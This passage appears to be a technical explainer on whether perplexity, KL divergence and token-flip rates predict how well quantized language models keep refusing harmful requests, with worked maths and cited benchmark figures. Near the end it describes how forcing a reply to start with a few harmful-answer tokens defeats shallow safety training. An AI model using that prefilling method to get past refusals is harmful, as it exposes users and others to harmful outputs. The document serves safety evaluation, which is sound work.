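# Perplexity and KL divergence as predictors of safety retention in quantized language models

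## What do perplexity, KL divergence and token-flip rate measure in a quantized model?

Quantization shrinks a language model by storing its weights, the numbers set in training, at lower precision. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has about eight billion weights at 16 bits each. Rounding them to between four and five bits cuts the file to less than a third of its size, small enough for a laptop or a single graphics card. The rounding also changes the model's behaviour, usually a little, so publishers of quantized models report how much each copy differs from the original. They most often report its perplexity, its KL divergence, or the share of next-token choices that change (a token is a word or a piece of one). All three are calculated from predictions on sample text. None directly measures a chat model's safety behaviour, especially its refusal of harmful requests. A publisher who relies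 on these metrics assumes that a copy that scores well still refuses what the original refused.

### Formats and bits per weight

A weight quantizer replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values. Q4_0, an older 4-bit scheme, works on blocks of 32 weights. According to the documentation from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, each weight becomes one of sixteen whole numbers, which is multiplied by a scale stored for the block to give back an approximate weight. If the scale has 16 bits, a block takes up 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. Many files also store their more sensitive parts at higher precision, so the "4" in a format's name is only nominal. A Q4_K_M copy of Llama 3 8B takes up 4.58 GiB, compared with 14.97 GiB for the 16-bit file, or about 4.9 bits per weight.

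A build is a quantized copy of a model made with one format and one set of settings, and the original is the 16-bit model it came from. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, and it can hold weights at many precisions. The GPTQ method rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) finds the weights that matter most to a layer's output and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision.

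GPTQ and AWQ need calibration text, a sample that the quantizer runs through the original model to identify which weights matter. Many GGUF publishers similarly use an "importance matrix", or imatrix, a file of statistics from such a sample. A build can look better when tested on the kind of text used to make it.

### Refusal and the refusal rate

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it is given, including harmful requests. Developers then train it further on example conversations and ratings of its replies, until it declines certain requests and answers the rest. Refusal depends on the same weights as grammar and arithmetic. There is no separate refusal component that a quantizer could routinely leave at full precision, so rounding the weights may disturb refusal along with everything else.

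To measure refusal, a tester gives the model a list of harmful requests and has a judge (another language model or a smaller classifier) label each reply as refusing or complying. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and any mistakes the judge makes affect the measured rate. Safety retention is how far a quantized model keeps the original's refusal and harmlessness on the same prompts.

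A model's refusal rate can stay the same after quantization even when its responses to individual prompts change. Suppose the original model and the quantized build each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests. The shift, or net change in the refusal rate, is zero. But the build may have answered five requests that the original refused and refused five that the original answered. The churn, or share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, would then be 10%. Anyone who wants a metric to predict safety has to decide whether it should predict shift or churn.

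### The four metrics

At every position in a text a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Write $p_t$ for the original's distribution at position $t$, $q_t$ for the build's, $x_t$ for the token that really comes next, and $T$ for the number of positions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, the standard definition in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*. For the original it is

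$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log p_t(x_t)\Big)$$

and for the build the same with $q_t$ in place of $p_t$. Lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means that, on a geometric average, the model gave the right token a probability of one in six. Only the probability of the right token enters the formula. How the model spread the rest over the vocabulary makes no difference.

The other metrics compare the two distributions directly. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, defines them over the same positions:

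$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\,\big(\log p_t(v)-\log q_t(v)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_t\sum_v \big|p_t(v)-q_t(v)\big|$$

$$\mathrm{flip} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max p_t \neq \arg\max q_t\big]$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It isn't symmetric, because the formula weights each difference by the original model's probability. It therefore rises most when a quantized build lowers the probability of tokens that were likely under the original. Felicio chose this direction to measure how compression changes the original model's predictions. Total variation (TV) is easier to picture, as the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The token-flip rate is the share of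 positions at which the most probable token differs. Many publishers report its complement as "top-1 agreement".

"Flip" has another meaning in this literature. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an answer flip, where a test answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. A single token flip may leave the final answer unchanged, or it may lead to an entirely different reply.

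A toy example shows how much these metrics can disagree. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the text has two positions, with A correct at both.

| | Original: A / B | Build: A / B | KL (nats) | Total variation | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.2 | B, still B |
| Position 2 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.382 | 0.4 | B, now A |

The original's perplexity is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The build's is 1/√(0.2 × 0.8), which is also 2.5, because the correct token's probability halved at one position and doubled at the other, and the two changes cancel. The two models are equally good by perplexity, but the mean KL divergence is about 0.24 nats, 30% of the probability has moved on average, and one of the two top choices has flipped. In the original, B's lead over A, called the margin, was 0.2 at both positions. The build widened it at position 1 and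 reversed it at position 2.

The flip in this example is an improvement, since the build now prefers the correct token, but KL divergence, total variation and the token-flip rate still register it as a change. They measure the size of a change without showing whether it is better or worse, so a build that now refuses more and one that now refuses less can have the same divergence.

### How llama.cpp computes them

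Most published figures for GGUF builds come from the perplexity tool that ships with llama.cpp. According to its documentation, *Perplexity*, contributors by convention use the test portion of WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, unless otherwise noted.

llama.cpp's perplexity tool computes KL divergence in two passes. In the first, the user runs the 16-bit original over the text, and the tool saves the model's output for the whole vocabulary at every scored position. The saved file is 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3. In the second pass, the user runs the quantized build over the same tokens, and the tool compares the build's distribution with the saved one at each scored position. According to the source code, *perplexity.cpp*, the tool cuts the text into windows and scores only the second half of each, so that every scored token has some context before it.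 With a 512-token window, the first 256 tokens serve only as context. The tool adds up the KL divergence from original to build across the scored positions. It also prints the percentage of those positions where the two models' top tokens match, labeled "same top p".

During these passes, each next token comes from the Wikipedia article, regardless of which token the model would have generated. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Both models receive the same prefix at every position, which makes their predictions directly comparable but also prevents an early difference from growing over the course of a reply. Because the text is from an encyclopaedia, the average includes no positions where a chat model begins to answer a request, which is where one would look for a refusal.

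The rows below show the tool's documented results for Llama 3 8B builds made without an importance matrix. The token-flip rate is 100% minus "same top p".

| Build | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | Mean KL (nats) | Token-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 14.97 | 6.233 | – | – |
| Q8_0 | 7.96 | 6.234 | 0.0014 | 2.3% |
| Q6_K | 6.14 | 6.253 | 0.0055 | 4.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 6.407 | 0.0313 | 8.1% |
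| Q2_K | 2.96 | 9.752 | 0.4451 | 28.9% |

The cancellation in the toy example also occurs here, but is milder. The Q8_0 build's perplexity is within 0.05% of the original's, yet its top token differs at about one position in 43. At Q4_K_M, perplexity rises by under 3%, but the top token changes at one position in 12. The tool also prints percentiles, which show extremes that the averages hide. At Q4_K_M, the correct token's probability falls by 0.6 percentage points on average, but by more than 56 points at the worst 0.1% of positions.

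These values depend on the model as well as the quantization format. The same Q4_K_M recipe gives a mean KL divergence of 0.013 on Llama 2 7B and 0.031 on Llama 3 8B. According to the llama.cpp documentation, perplexity is not directly comparable between models, and llama.cpp's figures are not directly comparable with those of other projects. The documentation also notes that fine-tuning typically raises perplexity even as people rate the model's output higher. This weakens the case for using perplexity as an indicator of safe behavior, because models also learn to refuse through fine-tuning.

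### Why quantizers moved towards KL divergence

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, while KL divergence measures how far the quantized model's predictions are from the original's. Dutta and colleagues class perplexity and accuracy as "capability" metrics, and KL divergence and answer flips as "distance" metrics. They argue that someone quantizing a model wants a drop-in replacement that behaves like the original, so distance is the thing to measure.

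Dutta and colleagues also explain why perplexity can miss so much. For four quantization schemes, they plotted how the quantized model's log-likelihood differed from the original's on each token of WikiText-2. The differences looked like roughly symmetric noise. Perplexity depends on the average log-likelihood, and symmetric noise averages out however large it is. They present noise only as a good analogy for compression, and the Llama 3 figures suggest that it fits mild quantization better than severe. At Q2_K, perplexity rises by more than half, so the damage isn't symmetric.

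Perplexity and KL divergence give different results mainly for good builds, and the reason is mathematical. The logarithm of the perplexity ratio is the average loss of log-likelihood per token, and its expected value would equal the KL divergence if the original model had generated the test text. People wrote the Wikipedia text used here, but it is a fair substitute when the model predicts it well. For the Q2_K build above, the logarithm of the perplexity ratio is 0.448 and the KL divergence is 0.445, which are nearly equal. For Q4_K_M the values are 0.028 and 0.031. For Q6_K they are 0.0035 and 0.0055, so the KL divergence is more than 50% larger. Measuring KL divergence instead of perplexity therefore adds little information about badly damaged builds, but more about builds that people would consider using.

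Publishers of quantized models have largely accepted the case against using perplexity to measure quantization error. Unsloth cites Dutta and colleagues and tells its users that "using perplexity is incorrect" for reporting this error, though it still lists perplexity next to KL divergence. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks*, from early 2026, shows that the two metrics can rank builds differently. It compares an MXFP4 build and a Q4_K_M build of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which are nearly the same size. The MXFP4 build has slightly lower (better) perplexity, at 6.600 against 6.605, but much higher (worse) mean KL divergence, at 0.027 against 0.019.

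### How publishers use the numbers

Publishers can also use KL divergence to choose quantization settings. Unsloth tested 121 configurations of that Qwen3.5 model, varying the precision of one type of weight matrix after another, and compared them by the 99.9th percentile of KL divergence, which reflects the positions where the quantized model diverges most from the original. Based on the results, it dropped MXFP4 from several of its mixed-precision builds and advised against quantizing certain layers heavily. When a publisher chooses settings to lower a metric, a low value is weaker evidence about anything the publisher did not measure.

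Independent testers rank builds the same way. *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, from the newsletter localbench, compared 53 builds of Google's Gemma 4 31B from four publishers. It recommended avoiding two of the publishers because at nearly every size someone else offered a smaller file with lower KL divergence. A later comparison, oobabooga's *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (2026), covered 87 builds from seven publishers.

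The main dispute is now about which text to use. Unsloth objects that many importance matrices are made from Wikipedia-like samples, so builds that use them do well on a Wikipedia test. llama.cpp's results are consistent with this objection but don't prove it. An importance matrix made from WikiText lowers the Q2_K build's KL divergence on WikiText from 0.445 to 0.332, but those figures don't show how much of the gain would carry over to other text. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* therefore uses about 250,000 tokens of coding, general chat, tool calling, science, non-Latin scripts and long documents, all formatted as chats. These six categories don't include harmful requests. The benchmark measures KL divergence on the tokens of the prompt, not on generated replies. For Gemma's Q8_0 build, the KL divergence was 0.069 on science and nearly seven times as high, 0.466, on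 long documents.

Unsloth has since added a test that compares text generated by the original model and the quantized build. Each model generates 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable one, for each of 300 prompts from outside Unsloth's calibration data. Unsloth reports that its heavily compressed builds of Qwen3.8-27B have a top-1 agreement of 77% but score 8% on this longer test, which it considers the better guide to real use. The test is closer to what a user sees, but it still measures fidelity on ordinary work, with prompts mainly from coding, terminal and mathematics benchmarks.

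### Three jobs for a safety metric

Someone quantizing a model might want to use any of these metrics for one of three safety purposes, which require very different amounts of evidence.

The easiest use of these metrics is to flag badly damaged builds. To do this, a metric only has to be reliably high when a model has broken down. In llama.cpp's results, the smallest Llama 3 8B builds, at about two bits per weight, have perplexities of 58 or more, compared with 6.2 for the original model. Most people would reject such a build without running a refusal test. The flag is still useful if it misses some unsafe builds, as long as nobody assumes that unflagged builds are safe.

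Mean KL divergence is useful for ranking acceptable builds, such as two 4-bit files with values of 0.014 and 0.019, only if the lower value usually goes with better safety retention. A similar link can't be assumed even for ordinary tasks. Unsloth acknowledges a case in which the build with the worse figures did better on coding and knowledge tests.

The most demanding use of these metrics is to justify skipping a safety test. The quantizer needs a rule, for instance that a build with KL divergence below some threshold will not lose more than two points of refusal rate, and the rule has to hold for untested models, formats and harmful prompts. A strong correlation across many builds would not establish such a rule. If the sample runs from 8 bits down to 2, a few badly damaged low-bit builds can produce a high correlation even when there is no correlation among the good builds, the only ones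 a quantizer would consider releasing untested. The quantizer therefore needs to know the worst loss of refusal rate among builds with low divergence, and how often it occurs.

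## What do these metrics predict about changed answers?

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with copies made by six quantization schemes. On seven benchmarks, the copies' accuracy usually stayed within about two percentage points of the original's, yet as many as 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The highest rate came from an 8-bit build of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, where accuracy also fell by 2.4 points. Answers flipped even when accuracy barely changed. A 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama 2 13B lost only 0.14 points on MMLU, but 6.5% of its answers flipped. The same thing happened on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems for which models had to write out their working. A 4-bit build of Llama 2 70B scored 0.9 points higher than the original, although 18% of its answers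 had flipped.

These counts exclude questions where the build changed one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the MMLU figures by about 43% overall.

### Why gains and losses cancel

The balance between the flips is odd because a right answer that changes can only become wrong, while a wrong answer to a four-option question can also change to one of two other wrong options. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, which is the gap in probability between the model's top two options. Llama 2 13B had an average margin of 0.72 on the MMLU questions it got right and 0.44 on those it got wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change.

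The 4-bit GPTQ build changed about 6% of the original's right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. Since the original got 54% of the questions right, the build went from right to wrong on about 3.3% of all questions. It also changed the original's wrong answers on another 6.7%, and nearly half of those changes were to the right option, a gain of about 3.2%. The loss and gain need not match in general, but they are close here because the original was right about half the time and its wrong answers changed more than twice as often as its right ones.

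*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) works out how many answers could change without changing a model's score. It defines correctness agreement as the share of questions that the original and quantized models both answer correctly. If each model scores 60%, agreement is 60% when they get the same questions right. It can't fall below 20%, because two sets that each contain 60% of the questions must share at least 20%. At that minimum, 40% of the answers go from right to wrong and another 40% go from wrong to right, so 80% flip while accuracy stays the same.

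Rababah and colleagues' measurements are hard to use. They report a WikiText perplexity of 5.54 for Mistral 7B and 6.98 for its 8-bit build, but 8-bit rounding barely changes perplexity in llama.cpp's tests. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, also drops from 81% to 71% at 8 bits and stays there down to 4 bits. The most likely explanation is that they tested the original and the builds under different conditions. They also infer a flip rate of 31.8% from their highest agreement, 68.2%, but the 31.8% includes questions both models got wrong. Their accuracy figures imply a flip rate of about 15.4%.

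### What KL divergence adds to perplexity

KL divergence tracks these changes much better than accuracy does. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and answer flips. (Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 when one reverses the other to 1 when they match.) The test was favourable, though, because they computed KL divergence on the benchmark's own answer options rather than on Wikipedia text, and because their builds ranged from some that flipped about 0.3% of answers to one that flipped 13.6%. Both quantities also measure distance from the original model, so the correlation doesn't show that KL divergence can predict whether a build gets better or worse.

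In an experiment supporting the argument that symmetric noise leaves perplexity unchanged, adding zero-mean random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B left perplexity at 5.70 at every noise level. At the highest level, the model's top choice was correct for 22% of tokens, down from 61%, and KL divergence had reached 5.67 nats.

Perplexity can stay exactly constant here only because the noisy values no longer correspond to probabilities that sum to one. A real build rescales its outputs so that they do, which after noise of this kind lowers the correct token's log-probability on average. Real perplexity therefore rises with noise, but for mild quantization the rise is tiny compared with the number of changed choices, as llama.cpp's figures for the 8-bit build of Llama 3 8B showed.

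### Why token flips grow as the square root of KL divergence

That 8-bit build also had a very small KL divergence, and Felicio explains how a small divergence can occur alongside so many token flips. The study compares 19 open models with 802 altered copies on five collections of text. About half of the copies have quantized weights. The others have some weights set to zero (pruning), missing layers, added random noise, or a compressed cache of intermediate results. Many copies share a model and a text, so the 802 copies provide only 54 independent model-and-text pairs.

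The explanation starts from the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Suppose quantization moves the logit of token $v$ by $\Delta z(v)$ at some position. The build's probability for that token is then the original's multiplied by $e^{\Delta z(v)}$ and rescaled:

$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)\,e^{\Delta z(v)}}{\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\Delta z(u)}}$$

Putting this into the formula for KL divergence gives

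$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\sum_v p(v)\,e^{\Delta z(v)}-\sum_v p(v)\,\Delta z(v)$$

When the shifts are small, the exponential can be expanded as a series. The terms proportional to $\Delta z$ cancel, and the largest remaining term is half the variance of the shifts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

Because variance grows with the square of the logit changes, KL divergence becomes four times as large if quantization moves every logit twice as far.

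Flips depend on the margin, which is easiest to handle here as a difference of logarithms, $g=\log p(i_1)-\log p(i_2)$, where $i_1$ and $i_2$ are the original's top two tokens. Quantization changes it by $\Delta g=\Delta z(i_1)-\Delta z(i_2)$, which merely doubles when the shifts double. The top token flips when $\Delta g$ is negative and larger in size than $g$. Let $\rho$ be the share of positions per nat of margin, for margins close to zero. A typical shift of size $|\Delta g|$ then puts a share $\rho|\Delta g|$ of positions within reach of a flip. About half of the shifts widen the lead instead of narrowing it, which leaves

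$$\mathrm{flip}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

So flips grow in proportion to the size of the shifts and KL divergence grows with its square. Combining the two gives

$$\mathrm{flip}\approx\kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

with a coefficient $\kappa$ that depends on how many close calls the text contains.

The data fit the square-root relation well. Among positions with small margins, a median of 50.4% of shifts narrowed the lead, close to the half assumed in the argument. The fitted exponents averaged between 0.48 and 0.53 on the five texts, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root. The relation holds from about 0.001 to 0.25 nats, which covers simple rounding at 5 to 8 bits and most 4-bit copies. At higher divergences, KL increasingly understates the flips, and at 2 bits simple rounding changes nearly every choice. llama.cpp's results for Llama 3 8B roughly agree. KL divergence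 rises 5.7-fold from Q6_K to Q4_K_M, so the relation predicts 2.4 times as many flips, and the measured rate doubles.

Halving a build's KL divergence should therefore remove only about 30% of the token flips. Felicio found this pattern in Gemma 3 models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Compared with ordinary 4-bit copies, these models had 29–57% of the KL divergence but 55–77% of the flip rate.

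### The same KL divergence on different texts

The coefficient $\kappa$ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so a KL divergence of 0.01 can mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of top tokens changed.

Most of this variation comes from averaging. Suppose two texts both have a mean KL divergence of 0.01. In the first, every token has a divergence of 0.01, so the average square root is 0.1. In the second, one token in ten has a divergence of 0.1 and the rest have none, so the average square root is only 0.032. If the chance of a flip at each token is proportional to the square root of its divergence, the second text will have about a third as many flips despite the same mean. GSM8K solutions are like the second text, since most tokens in a worked calculation are nearly certain and a few account for the divergence. In Wikipedia prose, the divergence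 is spread more evenly across tokens.

Felicio also checked how often ranking two copies by KL divergence gives the wrong order, counting only pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The order was wrong in 0.2% of pairs when both copies came from the same model and were scored on the same text, in 8.1% when the texts differed, and in 10.8% when pairs could differ in both model and text. Someone choosing between two copies on one publisher's chart can therefore trust the order for token flips on that text. But a KL threshold set on Wikipedia text doesn't carry over to chat replies, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for replies to harmful requests.

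### Total variation as a count of changed tokens

Total variation mostly avoids this problem. The ratio of the token flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. If 5% of the probability has moved on average, about 5% of the top tokens have changed.

The case of two competing tokens shows why the ratio is near one. A small shift $\Delta g$ moves the most probability when the tokens are tied, and less as the margin between them grows. If margins are spread evenly near zero, the average probability moved is $\tfrac12\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$, which is also the expression for the flip rate. In real text, large margins are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio, but tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. These effects roughly cancel.

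The ratio also held on new data. Felicio recorded predictions before scoring eight of the models on Python code. The ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, while three predictions about KL divergence each failed for at least half of them. In a test of three models from outside the study, 37 of 38 builds that used real quantization software or came from publishers stayed within the earlier range. This regularity is not guaranteed. Felicio proves that a top token can flip only if total variation at that position is at least half the margin in probability. The copies typically had about 16% of the flips that this rule would allow.

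Token flips are not answer flips, however, and the link to answers is much looser. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured total variation next to answer flips for five base models (models without chat training) on four question-answering benchmarks. They took total variation at a single position, right after the question, and scored answers by the likelihood of each complete option. Some of their results look like this:

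| Build | Benchmark | Total variation | Accuracy change (points) | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Q4_K | MMLU | 0.055 | +0.1 | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Q4_0 | MMLU | 0.221 | 0.0 | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q4_0 | CausalBench | 0.254 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Q4_0 | CausalBench | 0.166 | −1.2 | 98.7% |
| Gemma 2B, Q2_K | CausalBench | 0.269 | −1.5 | 4.6% |

On MMLU, total variation is four times as high for one Llama build as for the other, but the share of flipped answers is nearly the same. Qamar and colleagues treat the difference in total variation as a loss of fidelity that accuracy does not show. It may also come from probability shifting among tokens unrelated to the answer.

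CausalBench asks questions about cause and effect, in this case with two possible answers that are correct about equally often. The original Gemma 2B gave the negative answer to every question and scored 50.1%. Its Q4_0 build gave the positive answer to nearly every question and scored 48.9%, so almost every answer changed while accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. The 2-bit build had a higher total variation than the Q4_0 build but changed fewer than one answer in twenty.

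Felicio's argument depends on shifts narrowing a lead about as often as they widen it, which is a reasonable assumption over thousands of unrelated tokens. It can fail when a test repeats one kind of choice. A model that leans slightly towards "no" on every question will change all its answers if quantization shifts each one slightly towards "yes". Whether to refuse or comply is also one kind of choice repeated over many prompts, and an average over Wikipedia tokens would not reveal a shift specific to that choice.

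Qamar and colleagues prove in the same paper that grouping tokens into categories can never increase total variation. If total variation on the first token of a reply is 0.05, the combined probability of all the tokens that might open a refusal can have changed by at most five percentage points. This limit applies only to the first token, and a tester would have to measure total variation there, on harmful prompts, to use it. A model that always picks its most probable token can still switch from refusing to complying after a much smaller change.

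### Scores among near-original builds

Even a perfect count of changed answers would not show whether the changes do harm. Felicio gives the example of two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B. Both had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and nearly the same token-flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy on the benchmark while the other gained 4.8.

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this question on GGUF builds that people download, 28 of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. They measured each build's KL divergence on WikiText and its average score on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. All four authors work at ByteShape, which publishes quantized models, and both collections include its builds.

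The table gives the Spearman correlation between KL divergence and average score. If KL divergence is a useful metric, this correlation should be strongly negative, because a higher divergence should mean a lower score.

| Builds | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 builds) | −0.86 (41 builds) |
| Near-original | 0.00 (17 builds) | −0.24 (16 builds) |
| More degraded | −0.80 (11 builds) | −0.94 (25 builds) |

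KL divergence correlates strongly with quality across the full range of builds, mainly because of those with visible damage. The correlation disappears among the builds closest to the original, with KL divergence up to 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. Among these Qwen builds, the one with the lowest divergence, 0.008, scored 0.724, while a ByteShape build with a divergence of 0.050 scored highest, at 0.731.

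Nikolić and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 variants of the metrics, including median and 99th-percentile KL divergence, the perplexity ratio, top-1 agreement, longer passages of text, and KL divergence on the tokens of replies rather than on Wikipedia articles. All 14 correlated with the score over the full range, but none had a correlation stronger than 0.25 among the near-original builds. Choosing a better text may still give a fairer estimate of the distance from the original, but in these two collections it didn't make that distance a better predictor of quality.

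The result does not prove that the true correlation is zero. With 16 or 17 builds, the 95% confidence intervals run from −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral, so a moderately useful correlation remains possible, as Nikolić and colleagues point out. They also set the cutoff for "near-original" where the correlation was not statistically significant, so the result partly follows from the method. To check, they selected builds that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, whatever their divergence, and got correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. That avoids the circularity but narrows the range of scores, which weakens any correlation. The near-original Qwen builds all score between 0.707 and 0.731. If much of that spread is chance in the benchmarks, no metric could rank them, and a publisher would lose little by picking any of them.

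They then tested KL divergence on individual prompts, where it is most likely to work. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they measured the divergence on each reply from five near-original Qwen builds. It was 8–22% higher on problems the build failed than on problems it passed, too small a difference to identify failures. They also compared another build with each of five others on problems that only one of the two had solved. The build with the lower divergence was the one that had solved the problem in 42–49% of cases, slightly worse than chance.

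### Volume and direction

The explanation that Nikolić and colleagues offer is an identity that separates the number of changed outcomes from their effect. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ prompts. Compared with the original, a build gains some (it passes where the original failed) and loses others. Call the total number of changes the volume $V$, and the fraction of them that are gains the direction $f$. Gains minus losses is then $fV-(1-f)V=V(2f-1)$, and

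$$\text{score}_{\text{build}}=\text{score}_{\text{original}}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

The score stays the same if half of the changes are gains, no matter how many changes there are, and falls by the full $V/N$ if none are gains.

Among near-original builds, KL divergence correlated with the volume of changed answers at +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with the direction of those changes was −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, neither statistically significant. Across all builds, including the damaged ones, the correlation with direction was −0.70 and −0.86, respectively. Once a build has moved far enough from the original, its answers change mostly for the worse, and KL divergence begins to predict the score.

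The pattern varies by task. For near-original Qwen builds reasoning at length on a visual version of GSM8K, higher KL divergence correlated with lower scores (−0.51). Nikolić and colleagues suggest that a small deviation in a calculation can spoil everything after it, whereas many different programs can solve the same coding problem. If that is right, whether KL divergence predicts refusal would depend on how easily a small change early in a reply turns a refusal into an answer, which coding and mathematics benchmarks can't measure.

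### The same identity for refusals

These studies all measured capability or token choices, not safety. But the identity is arithmetic, so it also applies to refusals. The refusal rate on a list of harmful prompts replaces the score, a new refusal counts as a gain, and a lost refusal counts as a loss.

Suppose the original model refuses 450 of 500 harmful prompts, a refusal rate of 90%, and a quantized build changes the outcome on 40 of the 500. The churn, or share of prompts whose outcome changes, is 8% in every row of this table.

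| How the 40 changes fall | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | $f$ | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly in both directions | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Mostly losses | 35 | 5 | 0.125 | 84% |
| Every prompt equally likely to change | 36 | 4 | 0.1 | 83.6% |

A metric that perfectly predicted the number of changed answers would give the same value for the build that still refuses 90% and the build that refuses 84%. It would still put an upper limit on the drop in refusals, since 40 changed answers out of 500 can lower the refusal rate by at most eight points. But that limit requires the number of changed answers on harmful prompts, and the correlations above are for ordinary benchmarks.

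The last row of the table shows that refusal can fall six points even if quantization is no more likely to change a refusal than an answer. The original model refuses nine prompts for every one it answers, so random changes will mostly remove refusals. For the refusals lost and gained to balance, the quantized build would have to change 20 of the 50 answered prompts (40%) but only 20 of the 450 refused ones (4.4%), making answered prompts nine times as likely to change. On MMLU, wrong answers were typically only two or three times as likely to change as right ones, which was enough for balance because the models got many questions wrong. Refusals might still have much larger margins than the answers to borderline prompts, but that can't be assumed from multiple-choice results.

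A steady refusal rate can leave fewer changed answers undetected than a steady benchmark score can. By the overlap argument of Rababah and colleagues, two models that each refuse 90% of the prompts must refuse the same prompts in at least 80% of cases, so the churn can't exceed 20%. On the list of 500 prompts, a build could still answer 50 requests that the original refused and have the same refusal rate.

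## Why could refusal change when average divergence hardly moves?

A quantized model could stop refusing some prompts even though its perplexity stays close to the original model's and its mean KL divergence from the original stays low. There are at least four possible reasons. The average may include many tokens that have nothing to do with refusing. The original may refuse some prompts by only a narrow margin. The internal signal for refusal may be weak compared with the rounding error. Rounding may also damage some of what the model has learned much more than the rest. All four could be true, but they are supported by different evidence and predict different prompts that the model will stop refusing.

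### A few tokens can decide the whole reply

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a 200-token reply, and the first token settles whether it refuses. The original gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.4 to one that opens an answer. A build swaps the two probabilities and leaves the other 199 positions unchanged. The KL divergence at the first position is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.081 \text{ nats}$$

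and the mean over the reply is 0.081/200, or about 0.0004 nats. The 8-bit build of Llama 3 8B has more than three times that divergence on Wikipedia text. Yet if the model always picks its most probable token, the refusal has become an answer. If it samples from its probabilities instead, its chance of refusing has dropped from 60% to 40%.

A publisher who tests only on Wikipedia articles or chat prompts would miss even the 0.0004 nats, because neither includes the start of a reply.

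The example assumes that one token decides the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that this was close to true for the chat models of that time. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Even without safety training, the models seem to have learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows an apology.

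Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than how a reply starts, and Qi and colleagues found signs that it does. They measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every position of a harmful answer and found that it was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. When they forced a chat model to begin with several tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

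That divergence comes from safety training, though, and quantization doesn't seem to affect the start of a reply more than the rest. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version quantized to 5.7 bits per weight on 15 general prompts. The positions where the most probable token changed were spread roughly evenly over replies of up to 512 tokens, with an average position of 235. If the same holds for harmful prompts, the opening tokens are no more likely to change than any others, but a change there does more harm.

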